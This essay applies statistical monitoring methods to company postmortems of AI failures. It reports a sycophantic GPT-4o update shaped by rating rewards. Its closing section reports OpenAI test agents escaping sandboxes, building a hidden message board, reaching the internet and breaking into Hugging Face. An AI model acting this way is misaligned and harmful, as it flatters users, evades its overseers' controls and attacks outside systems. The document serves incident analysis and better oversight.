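Privacy rules slowed the investigation further, because Anthropic limits how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits protect users, but they kept engineers from examining many of the sessions they needed to reproduce the bugs. Submitted reports pointed to specific failures and gave engineers more freedom to read the conversations involved. Anthropic credits users' examples and descriptions with helping it isolate the causes. It also promised more sensitive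 evaluations that would run continuously on its live systems.

### The same pattern in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more problems, which came from separate changes and only partly overlapped in time. They affected Claude Code and related products. The company quickly confirmed that its API, which other companies' software connects to directly, was unaffected.

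| Problem | Began | Ended | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | Those left on the default setting |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Those resumed after more than an hour idle |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | Those with the new instruction |

Anthropic explains that each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. It gave almost the same account in 2025. The first complaints again resembled ordinary variation, and the evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

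The first change shows how a reasonable average can mislead. In Anthropic's tests, less reasoning made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. People with unusually hard tasks gained little from the speed and lost more in quality. Anthropic reversed the change after many customers said they would prefer the more capable setting as the default.

The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop. Small drops are hard to detect. If a model passes half of an evaluation's tasks, each version must attempt about 2,200 tasks for a fall of 3 percentage points to equal two standard deviations. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces that number, though probably not to a few dozen.

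Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, looked for evidence of the decline in her own records, analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). She found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic has not confirmed all her claims, but the symptoms she reported closely match the faults it found. Her sample was tiny compared with Anthropic's traffic, but the change was probably easier to see because she measured what the agent did at each step, over a long period and on similar work, so less unrelated traffic diluted it.

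In the meantime, some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints, according to Fortune (2026). A customer whose account is badly affected and a company whose averages look nearly normal can both describe their evidence accurately.

In the second postmortem, Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions with a broad set of evaluations for each model, and to have more staff use the same version as the public. It also promised gradual rollouts and a waiting period for problems to emerge when a change might make the model less capable. A gradual rollout helps with dilution and changes in mix, provided the company chooses the first users at random and compares them with everyone else over the same days. It would have helped least with the deleted reasoning, since few sessions in a small first group would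 have been idle for an hour and then resumed.

### A higher average for a worse model

The averages OpenAI checked for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, looked good. But the updated model, released on 24 and 25 April, was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

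OpenAI's usual checks before the release generally looked good. It ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy.

Some expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, had said that the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the numbers were favorable. It released the update because users in the test had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

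The problem arose partly because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings influenced both the training and the test. The update added a training reward based on these ratings, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a model trained to earn good ratings would tend to do well in an A/B test that counted them. The test was therefore a poor check on whether the ratings were misleading.

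An average also lets small benefits to many people outweigh serious harm to a few. Suppose that, in 10,000 conversations, an update earns 500 extra thumbs-up for pleasantness and encourages 10 people to make reckless decisions. Even if all 10 gave a thumbs-down, the overall score would rise. But they might well give a thumbs-up because the assistant agreed with them, and then the ratings would not reveal the harm however users were grouped.

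The period over which OpenAI measured satisfaction may also have mattered, because a user may enjoy one flattering answer but be worse off after a month of them. In its first statement, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The testers' sense that something was slightly off may not have been enough reason to stop the release. Testers may often feel this way about models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI has not published how often that happens. A company that stopped every release over a vague impression might release very little. A smaller step would have been to ask the testers for examples of what felt wrong, and then measure how often it happened. If the testers had produced a few flattering replies, OpenAI could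 have built the missing sycophancy evaluation before the release instead of after it.

Monitoring after the release caught the problem fairly quickly. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release on qualitative evidence of behavioral problems, even when A/B tests look good.

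### Splitting the charts into groups

Giving each group its own chart can recover the lost information. In the language example, charts for English and other languages would show both error rates rising. Separate charts also reduce dilution. Of the running example's 10 daily failures, 8 occur among 10,000 payment sessions. In that group, the classifier flags about 100 harmless sessions a day, give or take 10, along with about 7 real failures. Separating those failures from the noise would take about 17 days of averaging, compared with 1,100 days for the overall count.

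OpenAI's models developed a harmless but persistent habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors, and OpenAI found the source by breaking down the total. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, which did not look especially alarming at the time. Months later, OpenAI divided the mentions by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Relative to its share of responses, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

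Breaking down the goblin mentions by personality led engineers to a training reward that favoured creature metaphors. But people had to notice the goblins before anyone counted them. A third of the mentions came from outside the Nerdy group, and the habit had spread through training. It increased again in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality. A group with a very high rate can therefore point to the source of a problem even when the problem extends beyond that group.

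More charts also mean more false alarms. Suppose the company divides its sessions by 10 languages, 8 types of request, 5 platforms and 4 software versions. That makes 1,600 groups, with an average of 625 sessions and about 6 flags each per day. If every group were that size, a limit of three standard deviations above the average would raise an alarm at 14 flags. Small counts exceed such limits more often than large ones, so the company would get about eight false alarms a day in total.

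If all 10 failures fell into one of these groups, its chart would have about a 72% chance of raising an alarm on the first day, which is far better than waiting three years. But an engineer would have to find that alarm among about eight false ones. Weekly counts would work better. The affected group would have about 107 flags instead of its usual 44, and the company would get only about four false alarms a week, though about 60 more sessions would fail while it waited for the weekly count. If the failures were spread evenly over the 1,600 groups, none of the charts would reveal them.

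Software can do some of the extra work. OpenAI says in *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* that its coding agents tracked more than 1,700 investigations of performance alerts in just over three months, about 17 a day, and found the root cause in over 600. These alerts concerned problems such as slow responses, which software can measure directly. Investigating eight alarms a day about wrong answers would take more human judgment, and someone would need permission to read the sessions. Dashboards also protect privacy less when groups are small, because a count for six people may reveal something about each of them.

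The company also can't chart every possible group. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each session would define 1,048,576 groups, more than the number of sessions in a day. It would do better to start with the things its engineers change, such as the model version, the type of server and the standing instructions. A chart by server type might have exposed Anthropic's routing error in early August, whereas a chart by country would have divided the misrouted requests among dozens of lines. Exposing the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning would have required a chart of sessions resumed after an hour's break, which few people would think to make before they knew about the bug.

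## Why weak signals have to be combined

Splitting a chart into groups helps when failures are recognisable and somebody knows where to look for them. But some problems can't be recognised from any single session. Someone who passes stolen money through a bank account may ask the bank's assistant only ordinary questions, but in slightly unusual proportions. Each question is a weak signal, meaning it is only slightly more likely when something is wrong than when nothing is. The bank can find the account only by adding up evidence from many sessions.

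### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and 50% to even odds. New evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds apply before the observation and the posterior odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

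Turing called this rule the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which he wrote during the Second World War, long before it was published (Turing, 2015). In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two-thirds of those men die in their beds, compared with a quarter of men who die of other causes. Turing admitted that these figures were probably "hopelessly inaccurate". If a man died in bed, the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3. Multiplying the initial odds of heart failure, 1:4, by this ratio gives odds of 2:3, a probability of 40%.

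A second observation multiplies the odds again, and so does a third:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 × …

This multiplication is correct only if the observations are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a company can keep one running total of evidence and add to it after each session.

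### One account over 60 sessions

Suppose the million daily sessions in the running example come from 500,000 bank customers, who each use the assistant twice a day. One account in 100,000, or five in all, is used to pass on stolen money. The signal, a request to forward money within a day of receiving it, appears in 60% of sessions on those five accounts and 30% of sessions on the others.

| | Problem account | Harmless account | Likelihood ratio | Natural logarithm |
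|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal appears | 60% | 30% | 2 | +0.69 |
| Signal doesn't appear | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | −0.56 |

One appearance only doubles the odds, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. But on a problem account, the average session adds

0.6 × 0.69 − 0.4 × 0.56 ≈ 0.19

to the total. Reaching even odds from a prior of 1 in 100,000 takes ln(100,000), or about 11.5 units. At 0.19 a session, that is about 60 sessions, or 30 days of normal use.

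The direct calculation gives the same answer. A typical problem account shows the signal in 36 of 60 sessions and lacks it in the other 24. Multiplying together 36 ratios of 2 and 24 ratios of 4/7 gives about 101,000, which almost exactly cancels the prior.

The company also has to count the sessions without the signal. A typical harmless account shows the signal in 18 of 60 sessions. If the company counted only those 18, it would multiply the odds that the customer is a criminal by 2^18, or about 262,000, and conclude that an ordinary customer was probably a criminal. Counting all 60 sessions instead divides the odds by about 61,500.

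Even odds mean a 50% chance of being wrong, so they might justify a closer look at the account but not closing it. Reaching 99% certainty would take another 24 sessions on average. By chance, some problem accounts show the signal less often than expected, and only about half of all problem accounts would have reached even odds after 60 sessions.

### Which sessions belong together

A reviewer who reads one of these sessions would be right to close the case, because the chance that the account is harmless is still 99.998%. Sixty reviewers could each read one session from the same account, all decide correctly, and still miss the problem. Reading more carefully wouldn't help, because the evidence is the proportion of sessions with the signal. If the company randomly samples 0.5% of sessions, its reviewers have about a 4% chance of reading at least two of the 60.

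A chart that pools all accounts has the opposite defect, because it includes every session but doesn't show which account each came from. The five problem accounts add about 3 requests a day to a total of about 300,000, which varies by about 460 by chance. It would take about 575 years of averaging for the extra requests to stand out by three standard deviations. If the same records are grouped by account, a month of them is enough.

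The company therefore needs to group the evidence by the source of the problem, which may not be a single account. If a criminal spreads the 60 sessions over 30 accounts, each account has two sessions and about 0.4 units of evidence. Grouping the sessions by device, or by the account that receives the money, might bring them back together.

A group can also be too broad. Suppose 20 employees use a shared business account equally often, and one of them is moving stolen money. The signal appears in 31.5% of the account's sessions instead of 30%. Each session lowers the running total by 0.17 on average, almost as much as on a harmless account, because the other 19 employees' sessions outweigh the evidence against the one.

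The right unit for an AI agent might be a task it carries out in small steps over several sessions. For a faulty update, it might be the model version or server type, as with Anthropic's routing error. The same session can count towards several totals, but each total needs its own prior and likelihood ratios.

### Deciding when to stop

The company also needs a rule for deciding when it has enough evidence to act. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, proposed the sequential probability ratio test, which compares the running total of logarithms described above with two thresholds. The company treats the account as a problem if the total reaches the upper threshold, clears it if the total reaches the lower one, and otherwise waits for another session.

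The thresholds depend on how often the company is willing to be wrong. Write α for the acceptable chance of accusing a harmless account and β for the acceptable chance of clearing a problem account. Then, approximately,

upper threshold = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower threshold = ln(β / (1 − α))

With α at 1 in 100,000 and β at 10%, the thresholds are 11.4 and −2.3. By Wald's approximations, the test takes an average of about 52 sessions to reach a decision on a problem account and about 13 on a harmless one. A test with a fixed number of sessions would need about 80 to achieve the same error rates.

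The company would catch four or five of the five problem accounts and wrongly flag about five of the 499,995 harmless ones, so about half of its alarms would be correct. In the running example, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the weaker classifier's flags are correct. The comparison is loose because that classifier looks for a different failure, but it shows how much precision a company can gain by accumulating evidence before it raises an alarm.

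*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews the theory behind the test. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether or not there is a problem. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and follow the same distribution throughout. A customer's sessions usually don't meet these assumptions, because a payday or a house move can affect many of them at once. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1981 that the test remains close to optimal for some kinds of dependent data when the permitted error rates are very small, but the likelihood ratios have to take the dependence into account.

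*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) tested the method on real medical records. "Risk-adjusted" means the expected number of deaths depends on the patients' own risk of dying. One set of records covered deaths among older patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered patients for years before his arrest in 1998. The test could have raised an alarm about him in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. It could also have raised one about children's heart surgery in Bristol after a national register of heart operations appeared in 1991. It raised none about a team of heart surgeons in London.

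The researchers ran these tests after the event, when they already knew which records were suspicious. The 12-year gap between the two possible alarms for Shipman also shows that the choice of what counts as normal can matter as much as the test. An AI company would face the same choice when deciding whether to compare an account with all other accounts or only with similar ones.

### When the problem begins later

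Wald's test assumes that an account either always has the problem or never does. But a customer might use an account honestly for a year and then sell it to a criminal. The test would have cleared the account long before the sale. Removing the lower threshold would help little, because the running total would be about −134 after 730 harmless sessions, and would then take just over a year of the new owner's use to reach 11.5.

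The statistician E. S. Page published a solution in 1954, the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

For a daily count, x_t is the number of standard deviations by which that day's count exceeds its usual average. The allowance k is a small amount subtracted each day, and S_t is the running sum. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good days does not build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit, h.

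On normal days, x_t averages zero, so the allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero. If the average rises above k, the sum starts to climb. The best value of k is half the shift the company wants to detect (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). With a smaller k, the chart is better at detecting smaller shifts but slower to react to large ones.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the calculation with 15 simulated measurements and k set to 0.5. The first seven measurements come from a process with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The average then rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. None of the 15 measurements crosses an ordinary control chart's limits of 35 and 65, but the sum passes its limit of 5 on the fifth measurement after the change.

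| Measurement | x_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (last before the change) | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

A chart could do well on a single simulated series by luck, so statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of measurements before an alarm. A good chart has a long average run length when nothing has changed and a short one after a real shift. The table below gives the chapter's figures for a control chart with limits at three standard deviations, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, and an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). The EWMA gives 40% of the weight to the newest measurement and 60% to the previous value of the average, so each measurement counts for less as newer ones arrive.

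| Shift, in standard deviations | Control chart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the control chart, and it raises fewer false alarms. The control chart uses only the latest figure, so nine slightly high days in a row have no effect on the tenth day's result. But the control chart is faster for a shift of three standard deviations. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, Pollak and Krieger proved that a control chart has the best possible chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, for a given limit on false alarms. Many manufacturers therefore run both charts, and an AI company could do the same.

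In the running example, a control chart of the weaker classifier's daily flag count would take 70 days on average to detect a tenfold rise in the serious failure. A CUSUM with the settings in the table would take about 15 days, so roughly 1,500 sessions would fail before the alarm instead of 7,000.

Dilution still affects the CUSUM. If the original 10 failures a day began after launch, they would raise the count by only 0.09 standard deviations. Even a CUSUM designed for a shift that small would need more than eight months to detect it, and the classifier's usual count would have to stay perfectly stable throughout.

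The running sum works much better if the company keeps a separate one for each account. It can replace x_t − k with the logarithm of each session's likelihood ratio. If an account changes hands after a year, its sum starts near zero under the new owner and reaches an alarm limit of 11.5 after about 60 sessions. With that limit, harmless accounts produce at most one false alarm per 100,000 sessions in the long run, or 10 a day among the company's million daily sessions. Two or three of its 50 reviewers could investigate that many accounts in depth. Raising the limit by 2.3 would cut the maximum to one false alarm a day, but the company would need about 12 more sessions to notice a real problem.

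A company can also make the chart more sensitive just after repairing a fault, when it doesn't yet know whether the repair worked, by starting the sum above zero. In the textbook's example, starting it at half its limit cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to 6.4. The average time between false alarms falls only from 465 measurements to 430.

### Signals that matter only together

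Two signals can be worthless separately but informative together. Suppose a change of phone number and a payment to a new recipient each occur in 10% of sessions, whether the customer or a thief is using the account. Customers do these things independently, so both occur in 1% of their sessions. The thief mostly just looks around, but in 10% of his sessions he changes the phone number, so that the bank's warnings go to him, and then sends the money.

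| | Customer's sessions | Thief's sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| A only | 9% | 0% | 0 |
| B only | 9% | 0% | 0 |
| Neither | 81% | 90% | 1.1 |

Signals A and B each have a likelihood ratio of 1 (10% divided by 10%). Separate charts of A and B would stay at 10% even if thieves took over every account. Multiplying the two ratios would give 1, but the correct ratio for the pair is 10. The company therefore has to record when A and B occur together as a separate signal.

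A ratio of 10 is still weak evidence when the problem is rare. If thieves run 1 session in 100,000, a session with both signals has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being theirs. Each day, the company would see both signals in about 10,000 harmless sessions and one run by thieves, so it would still need to add up evidence over several sessions.

A small ratio, such as 0.1, would be safer than the zeros in the table. A zero would permanently clear an account the first time a thief changed the phone number without making a payment, or the first time the log missed a payment.

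### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios can also exaggerate the evidence when several signals have the same harmless cause. A novelist writing a thriller may ask a chatbot about poisons, guns, hiding a body, avoiding the police and forging a passport. Suppose each topic has a likelihood ratio of 4 for someone planning a crime. Treating the five as independent multiplies the odds by 4^5, or 1,024. But if people who raise one of these topics almost always raise the others, the correct combined ratio is close to 4.

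The same mistake can happen across sessions. The bank calculation used the same rate for every harmless customer, about 30% of sessions, but some customers habitually trigger the signal more often. Suppose 1 harmless account in 1,000 belongs to a shopkeeper who pays suppliers as soon as the takings arrive and triggers the signal in 60% of sessions. There would be about 500 such shopkeepers and only five problem accounts, which also trigger it in 60% of sessions. However many sessions the company observed, this signal could never raise the odds that an account is a problem above about 1 in 100. The running total would still climb past even odds, and the company would wrongly accuse hundreds of shopkeepers.

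A different kind of signal might solve this, but more of the same kind can't. For example, shopkeepers probably pay the same suppliers every month, while a criminal may pay accounts the bank has never seen. The company could also compare shopkeepers with other shopkeepers, or count a group of related signals only once. Each remedy loses some evidence if the signals were independent.

The likelihood ratios may also be wrong. A company with only five known problem accounts can't measure the 60% very accurately. If the true figure were 45%, the average session on a problem account would add only 0.004 to the total, and reaching even odds would take about 2,800 sessions, or almost four years.

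An error in the other direction would harm customers. Suppose the bank introduced instant transfers and the signal began appearing in 45% of ordinary sessions, but the company kept using the old ratios. After 60 sessions, about 7,000 harmless accounts would appear at least 50% likely to be passing on stolen money. The company would have to update its ratios regularly from a random sample of accounts to avoid mistaking a change in ordinary behavior for a rise in crime.

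### The cost of trying every combination

If pairs of signals can be informative when the separate signals are not, it is tempting to have software check every pair. But the number of pairs grows quickly. With 200 signals, there are

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900

pairs. If each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given period, the company should expect about 199 false alarms per period. Checking every group of three would mean 1,313,400 combinations and about 13,000 false alarms.

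The company could demand stronger evidence from each pair. To expect only one false alarm per period, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per pair. On a chart with normal variation, that raises the alarm limit from about 2.3 to 3.9 standard deviations, and many real coincidences would no longer reach it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, but these pairs are far from independent. Each signal belongs to 199 of them, so one faulty sensor or public holiday could set off many at once.

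Another approach is to look for suspicious pairs in one period and test them again in the next. If false alarms are independent across the two periods, about 199 pairs would pass the first test by chance and only about two would pass both. A real pair with an 80% chance of passing each test would have a 64% chance of passing both, and the company would learn about it one period later. Retesting works poorly when the harmless cause of a false alarm lasts into the second period, as it would if both periods were in December.

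The company should probably begin with a short list of signal pairs that have a known reason to occur together. For example, changing a phone number and then paying somebody new is a plausible way to steal money. A pair that software finds among 19,900 may be due to chance, so the company should ask for much more evidence before acting on it.

### How practitioners combine signals

There is a little evidence that companies already do this. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who work on machine learning systems in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants in two of the groups complained that extensive monitoring produced many false alarms about changes that did not affect the system's predictions or actions.

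One of those teams, at a medium-sized financial technology company, treats a shift as important only when several signals move together. For example, the share of missing values in one of the model's inputs might rise just as the model's predictions change. A team member said that "if you combine a couple of signals, you get a much cleaner signal".

Checking for missing values and changed predictions together makes sense. Missing values may do no harm if the model hardly uses that input, and predictions can change because of a holiday. When both happen at once, a broken input is more likely to be affecting the model's output. But the evidence is one team's description of its own practice, and the study doesn't measure how many false alarms the team avoided or how many real faults it missed.

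Requiring both signals to raise an alarm would almost certainly miss some faults. Suppose each signal catches 80% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of days. If they are independent, requiring both cuts false alarms to 0.25% of days but catches only 64% of faults. Adding up the evidence from both signals would be more flexible, because a very large change in one could still raise an alarm when the other hadn't moved.

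The same team also diagnosed a fault by comparing groups of customers. After the model's predictions shifted, some groups had more false positives and others had more false negatives. The change affected every group, which was an early hint that the cause was inside the system rather than in one group's behavior. The cause was an outage in a service the model depended on.

The relevant signals are often in different places. In four of the seven focus groups, participants said that gaps in monitoring made alarms hard to interpret. When predictions change, engineers can't tell whether a fault is the cause unless someone monitors the incoming data. They also can't tell whether a change in the incoming data matters if nobody monitors its effects. Different teams often own the two sets of measurements.

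Even the team that combined its alerts relied on people to connect configuration changes with sudden shifts in the data. It recorded each change, but a member said that "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with a shift. The team once took about two weeks to trace a problem to a configuration change in how source data entered the system. Comparing the two records automatically might have shortened the search, though a company that changes its configuration several times a day would also find many coincidences. Leest and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which combinations of information effectively reveal particular faults.

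## Cases in which the warning signs were recorded but not connected

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had records of related behaviour from as early as April, and some of its staff had seen parts of it by late May. But the company did not identify its own agents as the intruders until a week after the break-in ended.

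### The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal store, where most of the early signs appeared. At the time of the break-in, they were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs this test without some of its products' safeguards to measure everything a model can do. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the work.

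The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date | What happened | Who noticed at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a file to the package store for the first time | Nobody mentioned | None mentioned |
| 8 May | In training, an agent tries and fails to reach the internet through the store | Nobody mentioned | None mentioned |
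| 12–13 May | Agents leave notes for one another in the store, which becomes a message board | Nobody mentioned | None mentioned |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | An internal team, at about this time, sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | None mentioned |
| 27 June | An agent scans the internal network | A security tool, then responders, who trace the scan to ExploitGym and find the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
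| 4–5 July | The store fails under heavy use by agents | Monitoring software, then responders, who find that someone has gained administrator access | OpenAI takes the store offline, rebuilds it and adds restrictions |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | – | – |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Nobody mentioned | None mentioned |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which discloses the attack on 16 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face on 17 July whether its own data are affected |
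| 19 July | Accounts connected with the store behave unusually | A security tool | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The companies compare evidence and find the link |

Staff saw forbidden internet access about 46 days before the break-in began, and the June alert came 14 days before it. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise the agents as its own.

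By 17 July, OpenAI knew that somebody had attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's announcement that the attacker had carried out "tens of thousands of automated actions". OpenAI had discovered less than two weeks earlier that its own package store was compromised, and its logs had recorded agents looking for files on Hugging Face since May. But it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer rather than as a possible source of the attack.

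Each company held part of the evidence. OpenAI had the credentials its agents had collected, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store while investigating. If the companies had shared this evidence on 17 July, they might have found the link three days sooner.

### Signs that nobody noticed

Most of the May records look harmless individually. On 12 May, an agent couldn't open a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in the package store asking whether another agent had it. A reviewer who read only that agent's trajectory could reasonably have closed the case. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began leaving their own. No single trajectory contained the whole exchange, and a list of everything agents had written to the store would have made it much easier to see. The evidence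 was therefore more useful when reviewed for the shared store as a whole, as it was for the account in the bank example.

The failed attempt on 8 May was a stronger sign. That agent's task was to complete a spreadsheet, which didn't call for attacking the software around it. The same behaviour would mean less in ExploitGym, where agents are supposed to look for security flaws. A monitor that took the task into account could have given the spreadsheet case a much higher likelihood ratio.

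After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found trends that it had not acted on during training. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly often probed their surroundings beyond the limits of their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data, rose sharply. A dashboard that charted only the total would not have shown that increase.

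Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for this kind of probing because it helped them complete their tasks. A chart of completed tasks could therefore have shown improvement as the probing became more common.

The tasks were another clue. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with more time to reason joined the board more often. An alarm for long runs on unsolved tasks, combined with unusual activity in the store, might have flagged the right agents early. It might also have flagged many harmless ones, and OpenAI learned only afterward which combination mattered.

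### Signs that staff saw

In late May, the internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access. OpenAI had built the sandboxes to control that access, so this was already a clear sign of failure, whatever the agent did next. OpenAI does not say in its report which team saw this, whom the team told or whether anyone stopped the training.

The alert of 27 June is harder to judge. It was weak evidence by itself, because a network scan is roughly what one would expect from an agent told to find security flaws. But the responders then found that agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. An internal team had seen a message board and unauthorized internet access a month earlier. OpenAI does not say whether the on-call staff knew this when they advised against stopping the test.

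OpenAI responded much more forcefully to the outage of 5 July. It took the store offline that day, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the store's developer on 6 July. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but their own leaders, who were in charge of detecting and responding to incidents, did not know about it or understand why communication between agents mattered.

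The repair therefore addressed a software flaw but not the agents' tendency to look for such flaws and share what they found, a habit some of them had picked up in training. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

After that, the agents left plenty of evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied their messages with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that more than 50 agents found the main new board within hours and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, roughly 14,000 a day, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's report lists no alert between the rebuilding of the store and 19 July. Reading even a small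 sample of the board on 9 July would probably have been enough to stop the tests, but someone would have had to know the board existed.

### How much hindsight explains

OpenAI concluded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further, because an earlier response might have failed, as the repair of 5 and 6 July did.

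The appeal to hindsight has some merit. An investigator who knows about the break-in can search backwards from it to find the records that led to it. Staff in June had to read those records among all the others, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If its hacking tests set off a network-scan alert every day, the one on 27 June would have stood out much less than it does in a table of 11 events.

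But the lack of hindsight explains why the May notes went unnoticed better than it explains the decision of 27 June. The responders already had an accurate description of what the agents were doing. They lacked a forecast of where it would lead, but they didn't need a confident one to justify a pause. If a break-in would do 1,000 times as much harm as pausing a test, and a pause would prevent it, then pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1 in 1,000. Those numbers are invented, but a company that tests hacking skills with safeguards switched off should probably accept many unnecessary pauses.

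Some critics consider OpenAI's conduct before the break-in irresponsible. OODA Loop's *What Happened* includes a critique stressing that models created a message board during training, when OpenAI could not excuse their behaviour as part of a cybersecurity test. This is a good answer to the view that the early signs were simply normal for hacking tests, since the notes of 12 May came from an agent looking for a protein database.

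Other critics object that outsiders cannot check what OpenAI knew. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported calls for a fuller account, and OpenAI promised a technical report. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study. The Next Web reports that he also wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Such records would let outsiders judge how clear the signs had been, though they could also expose private data and working attack methods.

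METR's investigation doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later. The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside its scope, so the account of what staff knew in May and June comes only from OpenAI.

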